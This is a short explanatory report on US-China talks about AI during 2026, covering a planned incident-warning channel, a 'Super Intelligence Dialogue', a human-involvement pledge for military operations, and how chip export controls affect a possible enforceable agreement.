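American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under the current administration in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

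The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access took effect. Bessent said they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations unless a human is involved. This goes beyond a 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

None of these announced measures limits training, provides for inspections or sets a penalty. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China gives up little by calling for coordination while it is behind, since a shared limit would hold back the leader first.

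The United States might one day use chip controls to enforce an agreement with China, but the controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new restrictions among the threats to better relations. Washington could give China a reason to accept limits by offering to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, but it would then have fewer chips left to withhold if China broke the agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires.
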